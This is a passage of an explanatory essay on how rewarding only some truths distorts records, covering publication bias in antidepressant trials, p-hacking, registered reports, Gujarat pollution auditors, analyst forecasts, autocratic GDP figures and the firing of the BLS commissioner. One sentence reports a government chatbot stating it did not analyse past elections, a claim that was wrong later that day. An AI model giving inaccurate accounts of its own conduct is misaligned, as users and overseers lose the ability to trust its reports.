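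Another remedy is to make sources show more, such as by asking candidates for two references instead of one. Farina and colleagues say this always helps unless the audience has too little attention, but their results are less clear. With fifty balls available, letting senders show three balls instead of one barely changed how much they revealed, and the correlation between truth and guesses fell from 0.23 to 0.15. The fall may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

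Regulators can also require a summary of all the evidence, such as a nutrition label. A summary loses detail, somebody has to verify it, and the source may respond by changing what it summarises. Farina and colleagues cite Dranove and others (2003), who found that report cards on heart surgery led American providers to avoid high-risk patients.

### When the audience does not know the rule

Participants in the urn and number experiments knew how much evidence there was, and Enke's participants also knew exactly how the computer selected it. Most audiences know neither. Suppose a listener hears the report of three heads in ten flips. She thinks it equally likely that the reporter chose three flips at random before seeing the results or that he mentions every head and nothing else. Under the first rule, the probability that the coin favours heads would be 0.89, and under the second it would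 be 0.06. After weighting each rule by how likely it was to produce this report, she should put the probability at 0.51, barely more than the 0.50 she started with.

If half of all reporters really mention only heads, listeners who reason this way will be right on average. But they will learn almost nothing from this report, even if the reporter was impartial. If they misjudge how common selective reporters are, their beliefs will also be biased.

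With enough reports, a listener might learn how a reporter chooses what to report by comparing him with others. Davis points out in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* that this works when only a few people report selectively. A reporter of coin flips who favours heads will stand out among colleagues who don't. But if they would all suffer for reporting tails, they will leave out the same flips, even if each is trying to be honest. A reader who compares ten newspapers under the same pressure may take their agreement as confirmation.

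A rule that keeps changing is also hard to learn. On the morning of 30 September, the America.gov chatbot said that it did not analyse past elections. Someone who believed this would have been wrong later that day.

### Declaring what one leaves out

Davis suggests that people who omit facts to avoid punishment should tell their fellow truth-seekers how they choose what to report, if they can do so without being punished. Davis writes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". The coin example supports this, because a listener who knows that only heads are reported can correct for the missing tails.

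The experiments also support declaring the selection rule, but less strongly. Receivers trusted an A less when they knew that the sender had fifty balls, an adjustment they could not have made without knowing the number. But neither Farina and colleagues nor Enke included a comparison group that was not told the rule, so their results do not show how much declaring it helps. Many of Enke's participants passed a test on the rule and then ignored it. A reminder beside the numbers helped, so a newspaper would probably do better to say under each story what it left out than to publish its selection policy on a separate page.

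A declaration also has to be specific. One commenter on Davis's essay declared, as an example, that they generally avoided national politics online, especially gender and social justice, unless an issue was important to them personally or relevant to their other concerns. Readers can then tell that something is missing, but not how much or which side it would favour. The commenter also warned that lists of avoided subjects go out of date as new subjects become contentious. Updating a list takes time, and announcing that one has stopped discussing a subject just as it becomes contentious can be risky. The commenter recommended describing the rule broadly enough for readers to predict future omissions, but a broader description makes it harder to work out how much to adjust.

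Sources that profit from an audience's mistakes have little reason to declare what they left out. If a studio advertised that it had kept a film from critics because it expected bad reviews, it would probably lose whatever it had gained by withholding the film. Voluntary declarations will therefore come mainly from sources that do not want to mislead, such as Davis's truth-seekers. For other sources, someone would have to make declarations compulsory and check them, which requires access to the unpublished evidence.

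The evidence partly supports the view that reporting only some truths need not mislead. Audiences discount selected evidence, and they come fairly close to the right answer when they know how much the source had and see a good share of it, as when they saw three balls out of ten. When they saw three out of fifty, they were about 12 points too optimistic. They made this error despite knowing the numbers, practising for 15 rounds and earning more for accuracy, and few news readers have any of these advantages.

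## What journals and sponsors do to the scientific record

People who do not fully correct for omissions end up with wrong beliefs even when everything they read is true. Rewarding only some truths would do more harm if it also led sources to report falsehoods. The best evidence on whether it does comes from science, where researchers can compare what journals print with regulators' files and repeat the experiments.

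### Two records of the same trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to rely on. It must state in advance what it will measure and how it will analyse the data, then submit the results it got by those methods. The FDA's files therefore include trials that were never published in a journal. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these files with the journal articles on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

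The FDA judged a trial positive if the drug beat a placebo on the outcome the company had named in advance. The margin had to be statistically significant, meaning it would rarely arise by chance if the drug did nothing.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Never published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

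A doctor who read all the published trials would have found 48 of 51, or 94%, positive. By the FDA's count, 51% were.

The 23 missing trials only leave the record incomplete. But in the 11 that appeared as successes, the drug had failed on the outcome named in advance, and the article highlighted some other, favourable result as if it had been the main one. Two of these articles gave the original outcome less prominence, and nine left it out. Turner and colleagues call the classification their opinion, but anyone can check it against the FDA's files. Few articles in the whole set identified the primary outcome, so the writers could palter, that is, mislead readers without writing anything false.

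Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect as the difference between the drug and placebo groups, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. The average was 0.31 across all 74 trials. Across the published trials, it was 0.37 by the FDA's figures and 0.41 by the journals'. So missing trials account for about 0.06 of the exaggeration, and the way journals reported the published ones accounts for about 0.04. The drugs still worked better than a placebo, but the journals made them look about a third more effective than they were.

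Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Both are plausible, since favourable results increase companies' sales and journals have their own reasons to prefer positive findings.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published as failures, compared with only about one in ten for the older drugs. Six were never published, and two were published only in a joint article that presented a success. The average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, half the exaggeration found for the older drugs. The difference disappeared when Turner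 and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, but the FDA chooses those doses partly because they did well in trials.

The rules had changed in the meantime. In 2004 leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. These reforms may explain the improvement, but so could lawsuits and bad publicity, and four drugs are a small sample. The government has hardly enforced the law, leaving more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

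### Honest results, exaggerated average

Leaving out weak results exaggerates an effect even if every research team reports its result honestly. Suppose a drug lowers patients' depression scores by 2 points more than a placebo does, and ten teams each run a small trial. Because patients vary, the teams find differences of −2, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 6 points, which average 2. In trials this small, only a difference of at least 4 is statistically significant. If journals publish only the significant results, readers see 4, 4 and 6, which average 4.7, more than double the true effect.

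Larger trials reduce the problem. If each trial had four times as many patients, the results would scatter half as widely. They might be 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a difference of 2 would be significant. Journals would then publish seven of the ten trials, with an average difference of 2.6. The newer antidepressant trials were typically about three times as large as the older ones, which may be another reason why the journals exaggerated less.

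The drug in this example works, so readers are wrong only about how well. If a treatment does nothing, the same filter produces an entirely false record. Robert Rosenthal, a psychologist who later worked on the 2008 antidepressant study, named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts Rosenthal's worst case, in which, without anyone lying or using a poor method, journals fill with the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance while the other 95% stay in researchers' drawers.

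### Making a result significant

Researchers who need a significant result can try different outcomes, subgroups or statistical methods until they get one. This is called p-hacking, after the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. Results usually count as significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

If researchers test a useless drug on ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one comes out significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty outcomes it is 64%. Outcomes in real trials tend to be related, which lowers these figures, but researchers can multiply the options again by varying the analysis. An article that then reports only the significant result gives a real number from the trial, but its claim that chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time is false, because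 that figure assumes a single test chosen in advance.

One article combined two of the newer antidepressant trials, neither of which had shown a significant benefit. Turner and colleagues calculated that combining them by the planned method gives an effect size of 0.10, which chance could easily explain. The article used a different method of handling patients who had dropped out, and its combined result was significant. It didn't mention that each trial had failed on its own until the fifth page of the results.

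Selective analysis and reporting can make almost any claim look well supported. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published a series of studies that seemed to show people can sense the future. According to *Study preregistration*, critics attributed his findings to multiple analyses, selected data and hypotheses formed after he had seen the results. They also noticed that his methods resembled those of mainstream psychology, so many ordinary findings might be equally spurious.

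### Labs that never cheat

P-hackers may know what they are doing, but *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) shows that false findings can multiply even if every scientist is honest and nobody responds to incentives. The paper's model works like the newsletter example in the first section, where the cheerful newsletters survived because the gloomy ones lost their subscribers.

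The model contains 100 labs, and one in ten of the new hypotheses they test is true. Each lab has a power *W*, its chance of detecting a true effect, and a level of effort *e* between 1 and 100. More effort lowers a lab's chance of getting a positive result when the hypothesis is false, which is *W*/(1 + (1 − *W*)*e*). Effort also takes time, so labs that put in more of it start fewer studies. At each step, a lab starts one with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ *e*. Journals publish every positive finding on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

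These formulas give the following results for labs with a power of 0.8 over 1,000 steps.

| Effort | Studies | True findings published | False findings published | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 50 | 28 | 36% |
| 15 | 765 | 61 | 138 | 69% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 600 | 88% |

The least careful lab publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It also makes more true discoveries, but readers would have to separate them from 600 false ones.

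In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, one of the older labs closes after each step and a new lab replaces it. The new lab copies its methods, with small random changes, from the most successful of ten randomly chosen labs, and success depends on publications. All labs start with an effort of 75. When the researchers held statistical power fixed, effort fell over the generations and the share of false findings rose.

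Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model, so that labs repeated each other's studies. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it, but effort still collapsed. When they forced labs to devote half their studies to replication, effort fell more slowly but eventually fell to its minimum. Careful labs could do better on average under these rules, but a few careless labs always escaped detection and published the most. New labs copied the top performers, so they adopted the careless labs' methods.

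This result depends on publications deciding careers. Smaldino and McElreath accept that hiring committees also consider the quality of a candidate's work, and that this may be enough to protect some fields. Their evidence from real science is consistent with the model but does not prove it. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this had not improved in five decades despite repeated warnings from statisticians. Biologists newly hired by France's national research centre had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

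### What happens when researchers repeat the studies

The largest recent test of published findings comes from a programme funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The replications produced a significant result in the same direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% when each paper counts once, and a significant result that conflicted with the original pattern for about 9% of the claims. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications.

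The failed replications don't show that half of the original claims were false. In the example of the ten small trials, the drug always works, but a team repeating one of the three published trials at the same size would have only a 3 in 10 chance of a significant result. With four times as many patients, the chance would be 7 in 10. Most of the DARPA replications were large enough to be almost certain of detecting an effect as big as the original one, but if selection had inflated that effect, they could miss the smaller true effect. Replications can also fail because they differ from the original study in some way that matters.

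The success rate also varied from 29% to 75% across the 13 definitions of success that the replication teams compared. These results are compatible with either a record full of real effects that journals have exaggerated or a mixture of accurate and false findings. The drop in effect size is harder to dismiss. In a separate sample of 200 papers, 90% of the claims were statistically significant, so the results had clearly been filtered in a way that inflates effects.

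### Accepting papers before the results exist

Journals can remove that filter by deciding whether to publish a study before its results are known. In a registered report, researchers submit their question and methods before collecting any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. *Practical routes to preregistration* traces the format to the journal *Cortex* in 2013 and counts more than 300 journals that now offer it. The journal still chooses which studies to publish, but it has only their questions and methods to judge them by.

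*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 standard papers in psychology. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Some of the gap could come from the kinds of hypothesis tested, because authors choose the format and may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt or for repeating studies they distrust. But 96% is suspicious even without a comparison. If every hypothesis in the standard papers had been true and every study had had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, only 80% of the results would have been positive. Either psychologists ran unusually powerful studies of hypotheses that were nearly always right, which the reviews of statistical power make hard to believe, or many negative results were left unpublished or turned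 into positive ones before publication.

Weaker commitments seem to have smaller effects. Researchers can preregister a study by recording their plan publicly, without any promise from a journal. *Preregistration in practice* cites two comparisons that pooled such studies with registered reports. One found positive results in 64% of preregistered publications and 79% of others, and the other found 48% and 66%. Authors chose whether to preregister in these comparisons too. The Center for Open Science, which promotes registered reports, proposed a *Randomized Trial of Registered Reports* (2022), which could separate the effect of the format from the choices of the people who use it.

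Accepting papers before their results are known does not seem to lead journals to publish duller or more careless work. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with standard papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and no less novel, and standard papers did not score higher on any of 19 criteria.

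The parapsychologist Martin Johnson introduced a similar policy at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s, before *Cortex* introduced its version. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, compared papers handled under Johnson's policy with the others that the journal published over 17 years. They found circumstantial evidence that deciding in advance whether to publish had reduced questionable practices.

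### The case for publishing selectively

Publishing results regardless of what they show has a drawback, because readers have limited time. In 2022, the economists Alexander Frankel and Maximilian Kasy asked which results an editor should publish if the only goal is to help readers make good decisions. According to *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (Jagadeesan and Viviano, 2025), they concluded that the editor should publish results that are surprising enough.

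Suppose readers expect a treatment to have no effect, but their uncertainty about this equals the uncertainty in a new study's result. They will then move their estimate halfway to that result, so a reported effect of 3 moves it to 1.5 and a reported effect of 1 moves it to 0.5. In the model, the expected benefit of publishing is the square of this shift, or 2.25 for the larger effect and 0.25 for the smaller one. If the burden on readers' attention is 1 on the same scale, the editor should publish only the larger effect. The general rule in Jagadeesan and Viviano's slides is to publish a result *X* if its size exceeds √*c* × (*S*² + *η*²)/*η*², where *c* is the burden on readers' attention, *S*² is the variance of the study's error, and *η*² is the variance of readers' prior beliefs. The cutoff in this example is 2.

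These readers are not misled, because by moving only halfway they allow for the chance that luck has exaggerated the result. If they see no study, they continue to expect no effect, and on average they are right, because the editor withholds small effects in both directions. The editor would also publish a surprising harm as readily as a surprising benefit. The antidepressant trials, by contrast, were filtered in favour of results that helped sales, and some failed trials were published only after they had been presented as successes.

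Frankel and Kasy assume that researchers report what they find. Under their rule, a researcher who found an effect of 1.8 would be tempted to adjust the analysis until the effect passed 2. Jagadeesan and Viviano instead assume that researchers can exaggerate, but that doing so has a downside, such as a risk to their reputation. They find that the editor should raise the cutoff and publish results just below it some of the time. Suppose the downside of exaggerating by one point is half as large as the benefit of a publication. The editor could always publish effects of 3 or more, never publish those below 1, and publish an effect of 2 half the time. Exaggerating a 2 into a 3 would then raise the chance of publication from 50% to 100%, which would only just offset the downside.

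Even under the best publication rule, some researchers exaggerate slightly. The editor could prevent this by ignoring results, as journals do with registered reports, but would then take up readers' attention with findings that change no decision. Jagadeesan and Viviano conclude that publishing a few mildly manipulated results is better.

Their argument is strongest for a journal that busy doctors read from cover to cover. It applies less to databases, where an unsurprising result takes up no one's attention until somebody looks for it. Most doctors spend no time on the FDA's files, but without those files Turner and colleagues could not have measured how much the journals exaggerated. The model also depends on an editor who wants readers to be right, and a sponsor with a product to sell may not want that.

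### Misleading policymakers with genuine studies

A sponsor can do a lot of damage without manipulating any result. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020), by the philosophers James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner, models this, based on the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. Scientists in the model know that a familiar option succeeds half the time. They test a new option, which is actually better, and share their results. Policymakers run no tests and learn from both the scientists and an industry that wants them to stay with the familiar option. The industry shows them only genuine results, but chooses those in which the new option did badly.

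Suppose the new option is a treatment that succeeds 60% of the time, and each study has ten patients. By chance, about 17% of studies will record fewer than five successes. If the industry pays for 100 studies and releases only those 17, policymakers will see about 61 successes in 170 patients. If independent scientists run 20 studies of the same size and publish them all, they will report about 120 successes in 200 patients. Policymakers who combine the published results will count 181 successes in 370 patients, or 49%, and conclude that the new treatment is no better than the old one.

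This strategy depends on small studies. If the industry spread the same 1,000 patients over ten studies of 100, each study would have less than a 2% chance of recording fewer than 50 successes, and the industry would probably have nothing to release. The industry can also save money by publicising the misleading studies that independent scientists produce by accident. About three of their 20 small studies would suit its purpose, and a larger field would produce more.

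The policymakers in the model reason correctly from the studies they see, but they treat the industry's studies as if nobody had selected them. Telling them that the industry had run 100 studies would help, but probably not enough, because receivers in the urn game corrected too little for selection even when they knew how many balls the sender had.

### Withholding findings to prevent harm

Editors can also select results for moral reasons. In August 2022 the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published guidance that lets its editors request changes to a paper, or in serious cases refuse it, if publication could harm the groups it describes. The editors defended this as an extension of research ethics, arguing that existing rules protect study participants but that a published paper can also hurt people who never took part.

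In *Prosocial Motives Underlie Scientific Censorship by Scientists* (2023), Cory Clark and colleagues took a more critical view of such decisions. They define scientific censorship as obstructing ideas for reasons other than poor scientific quality. They argue that scientists often do the censoring themselves, to protect their own reputations, their colleagues or vulnerable groups. Such censorship is hard to detect, because a reviewer who thinks a finding is dangerous can reject the paper for a flaw in its methods. Clark and colleagues want journals to be more open about why they reject papers, so that others can study the harms and benefits of censorship.

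Part of the guidance need not distort the record. An editor can ask an author to remove an insulting phrase, or an unsupported assumption that one group is inferior, without changing the findings. But refusing a paper because of its findings distorts the record, even when the editor means well. Suppose two groups do equally well on some test, and in ten small studies the disadvantaged group's average score differs from the other group's by 4, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, −2, −2 and −4 points. If editors refuse the three studies in which it scored lower, it will be ahead by an average of 1.1 points in the remaining seven, and readers will believe in a difference that does not exist.

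A defender of the guidance could cite Kitcher's argument that a prejudiced public will treat weak evidence for a prejudice as proof. If he is right, publishing all ten studies might mislead more people than publishing seven, though editors would have to predict this for each paper. The journal has at least announced its policy, but readers could correct for it only if they knew how many papers it had rejected and what those papers found.

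## Official statistics, audits and forecasts under pressure

The FDA's files show what medical journals left out or rewrote, but not what the journals would have printed under different incentives. Economists in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of different incentives on pollution auditors. They changed how half of a group of factories got their auditors, then had independent technicians remeasure the pollution.

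### Auditors who worked for the polluter

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's Pollution Control Board. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, sample wastewater and chimney smoke, and report the results on a standard form. The board could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, but it rarely checked their work.

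*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites audit prices as evidence that many auditors were not doing the work. A proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, then roughly $800. But factories said they paid 24,000 on average, and both factories and auditors said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000.

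The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of measuring.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not when one would happen.
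4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at factories under the old system. The results did not affect anyone's pay, so they show how auditors reported when they did not expect to be checked.

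The legal limit for dust from chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of factories met it, and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found 59% of factories above the limit and only 19% in that range. They also found more factories with very low readings than the auditors had reported, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure.

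Duflo and colleagues conclude that the auditors fabricated data. The articles on antidepressants had mostly misled readers with real results, but the auditors could not do that as easily. Their form required a reading for every pollutant, so an auditor who wanted to please a dirty factory could not leave out the high readings.

The table gives approximate figures for all pollutants, calculated from the study's estimates.

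| System | Readings within the limit, by back-check | Readings within the limit, by auditor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| New | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The new system removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance, even though the auditors still worked for money and nobody had asked them to value truth more highly. This is good evidence that the form of the reward determines whether auditors report truthfully.

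The audit experiment is also stronger causal evidence than the comparisons of registered reports with standard papers, because factories were assigned to the new system at random, whereas scientists choose which format to use. The back-checks also let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the whole experiment, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. More honest firms joining the new system cannot explain that difference.

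### What the experiment cannot separate

The new system combined random assignment of auditors, central payment of their fees and back-checks of their readings, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, those known to be lenient would still win business, whoever paid them. An auditor assigned at random could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings.

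Reported pollution under the new system was falling during the first year, before the bonus for accuracy was introduced. It jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, while reports under the old system stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have caused the jump.

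Factories also responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at those in the old one, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

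The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose, because a factory risked little from an honest report of a small breach. The board threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

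The board approved a reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. 3ie's description of the reform includes random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, but no bonus for accuracy. *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, also describes the changes as part of what the experiment tested. Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits could fade if back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

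### Optimists on Wall Street

Conflicts of interest like the one in Gujarat also arise in finance, where companies often pay the agencies that rate their debt. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

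Brokerage analysts' earnings forecasts can be checked sooner than credit ratings, because companies publish their real earnings within months. In 2003 the economists Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik compared analysts' forecasts with their later careers. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but so were analysts who were more optimistic than their peers, even after Hong and Kubik allowed for accuracy. For example, if a company earns $1.00 a share, an analyst who forecast $1.10 has better career prospects than one who forecast $0.90, although both were equally wrong.

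Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, when the analyst's own firm had underwritten the company's shares (helped to sell them to investors) and during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. In both situations the firm had more to gain from enthusiastic buyers. Employers decided how much accuracy would count, so they could still reward optimism even though the forecasts were tested publicly and fairly quickly.

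Hong and Kubik could not assign optimism at random, so optimists may have got better jobs for another reason, such as being good with clients. Their finding also does not prove that any analyst inflated a forecast to get ahead. But if firms keep promoting optimists, the most prominent forecasts will be biased upwards even if every analyst is sincere.

### Rain that did not fall

Weather forecasters learn within hours whether they were right. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared the American broadcaster's online forecasts with the weather at 42 places over 14 months from November 2004. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts averaged 23%, while rain fell in 18% of cases. Forecasts between 40% and 90% were about right.

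Nate Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise* reports that the Weather Channel deliberately overstated small chances of rain, roughly because viewers resent getting wet more than carrying an umbrella they don't need. The simplest version of this explanation does not fit the channel's forecasts. As in the earlier example of the town that feared floods, a forecaster who faces a heavier penalty on rainy days should multiply the odds she believes by the extra weight. Turning 5.5% into 20% takes a weight of about 4.3. With that weight, rain would follow a 60% forecast only 26% of the time, but the channel's same-day 60% forecasts were accurate.

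Bickel and Kim suggest that the software was at fault. The channel's forecasters chose a description such as "partly cloudy" instead of setting the probability directly, and a program adjusted the numbers to fit it. The program seemed to treat all chances below 30% as much the same, because they all counted as dry weather. Both this explanation and Silver's could be true if forecasters worried mainly about rain on days they had called dry.

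Some of the channel's errors probably had nothing to do with pleasing viewers. Its forecasts for more than six days ahead were also unreliable, even though people rarely edited them. Eight days ahead, the computer gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. A skewed record is therefore weak evidence that a source was rewarded for reporting only some truths, unless we also know how the source produced the record.

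Checking a forecast also requires a record of it, even when the result comes quickly. The Weather Channel did not archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim had to copy them from its website every day.

### Checking economic growth from space

Outsiders cannot resample a country's economy the way the colleges resampled wastewater, so *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) used satellite measurements of light at night instead. Places tend to get brighter as their economies grow, and governments would find it hard to fake the light.

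Martinez compared how much growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, democracies and autocracies reported for the same increase in night-time light. Suppose light grows by 10% in a democracy and an autocracy, and the democracy reports GDP growth of 3% while the autocracy reports 4.05%. If light follows real output in the same way in both, the autocracy has overstated its growth by 35%, because 4.05 is 1.35 times 3. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about that much.

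The exaggeration in the growth rate compounds each year. An economy that really grew by 3% a year for 20 years would be 81% larger. If its government reported 4.05% every year, official figures would show it as 121% larger.

The estimate depends on light and output being related in the same way under both kinds of government. They might not be, for example if autocracies invest more in industries that add to GDP without adding much light. Martinez's earlier draft from April 2018, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, found that differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification could not explain the gap. Such checks cover only the differences that a researcher has thought of and can measure.

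The timing of the gap is better evidence, because a permanent difference between economies would not make the gap change. In the draft, it was wider in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country stopped qualifying for foreign aid and so no longer gained anything by looking poor. Heavy government spending could explain the pre-election widening without any misreporting, if it raised GDP without increasing night-time light. Martinez also found a wider gap where governments faced weaker constraints on exaggeration.

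The 35% is an average, so it does not show that any particular autocracy lies. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Satellites to Authoritarian Regimes*, the draft sorted countries by their scores from Freedom House, which rates political freedom. Governments with similar scores may treat their statisticians quite differently. Satellites also cannot show whether officials exaggerate by inventing output or by picking whichever defensible method gives the highest figure.

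### The dismissal of a statistician

Governments sometimes punish statisticians for unwelcome results. In an extreme case, the Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because of their findings, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* The American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* reports that the director of the US Bureau of Justice Statistics lost his job in 2005 after refusing to alter a summary of a survey on traffic stops to suit political appointees. The dispute was over the summary's wording, which can mislead readers even if the data stay the same.

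The most prominent American case began on 1 August 2025, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and said the numbers were "RIGGED" to make him and other Republicans look bad.

Trump's statements show the pressure, but he gave no evidence that anyone had rigged the figures. The American Statistical Association points out that the commissioner has no part in producing the job estimates and sees them only shortly before their release. The bureau routinely revises the estimates as more employers reply to its survey. Trump also accused McEntarfer of inflating the numbers to help Kamala Harris in the 2024 election. But in August 2024, before the vote, the bureau announced that it had overstated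 job growth by about 818,000 over the year to March 2024, which was unlikely to help Harris.

A year after the dismissal, Mutikani (2026) reported in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that there had been no evidence of manipulation and that the bureau had continued to publish job losses and a jump in inflation. To replace McEntarfer, Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised the bureau. The White House withdrew the nomination because he lacked the votes, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Pulls Antoni’s Nomination for Head of BLS* (2025). On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had worked at the bureau since 2015, by 51 votes to 47. A few hours earlier, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal.

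Since Matsumoto took over, the figures have moved in both directions. IndustryWeek's *October Jobs Report* (2026) lists a gain of 165,000 jobs in October and a revised gain of 60,000 for September, up from 29,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that a month later the bureau announced a loss of 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and cut 78,000 jobs from its figures for September and October.

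These reports show that the bureau did not suppress all bad news, but they don't rule out a small slant. If the true loss in November had been 20,000, a reported loss of 6,000 would still have looked like bad news. The bureau compares its survey with employers' tax records every year, which should reveal any lasting slant in the monthly figures unless someone altered those records too.

Secret changes would also need the cooperation of career staff. The commissioner is the only political appointee among roughly 2,000 employees, according to Smith in *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency*. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*, the economist Heidi Shierholz predicts whistleblowers would expose any meddling, and thinks lost trust and resources might do more damage in the long run. People who distrust sound figures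 can form false beliefs. For example, an investor who wrongly suspects a slant and adds 50,000 to every reported job loss will have less accurate beliefs than one who takes the reports at face value.

The bureau already publishes less because it has lost resources. Mutikani reports that the bureau shrank the sample of prices behind its main inflation measure and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown also left the country without an unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in the bureau's history. There is no sign that anyone chose these cuts because of what the missing figures would have shown.

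Firing McEntarfer put only indirect pressure on the job figures, because she did not compile them. The administration's plan to strip job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees, mostly career staff who work on policy, may threaten the figures more directly. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, told Mutikani she feared the plan would extend to the statistical agencies. If it did, the people who compile the figures would also be easier to fire.

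## Language models trained for approval, sales and persuasion

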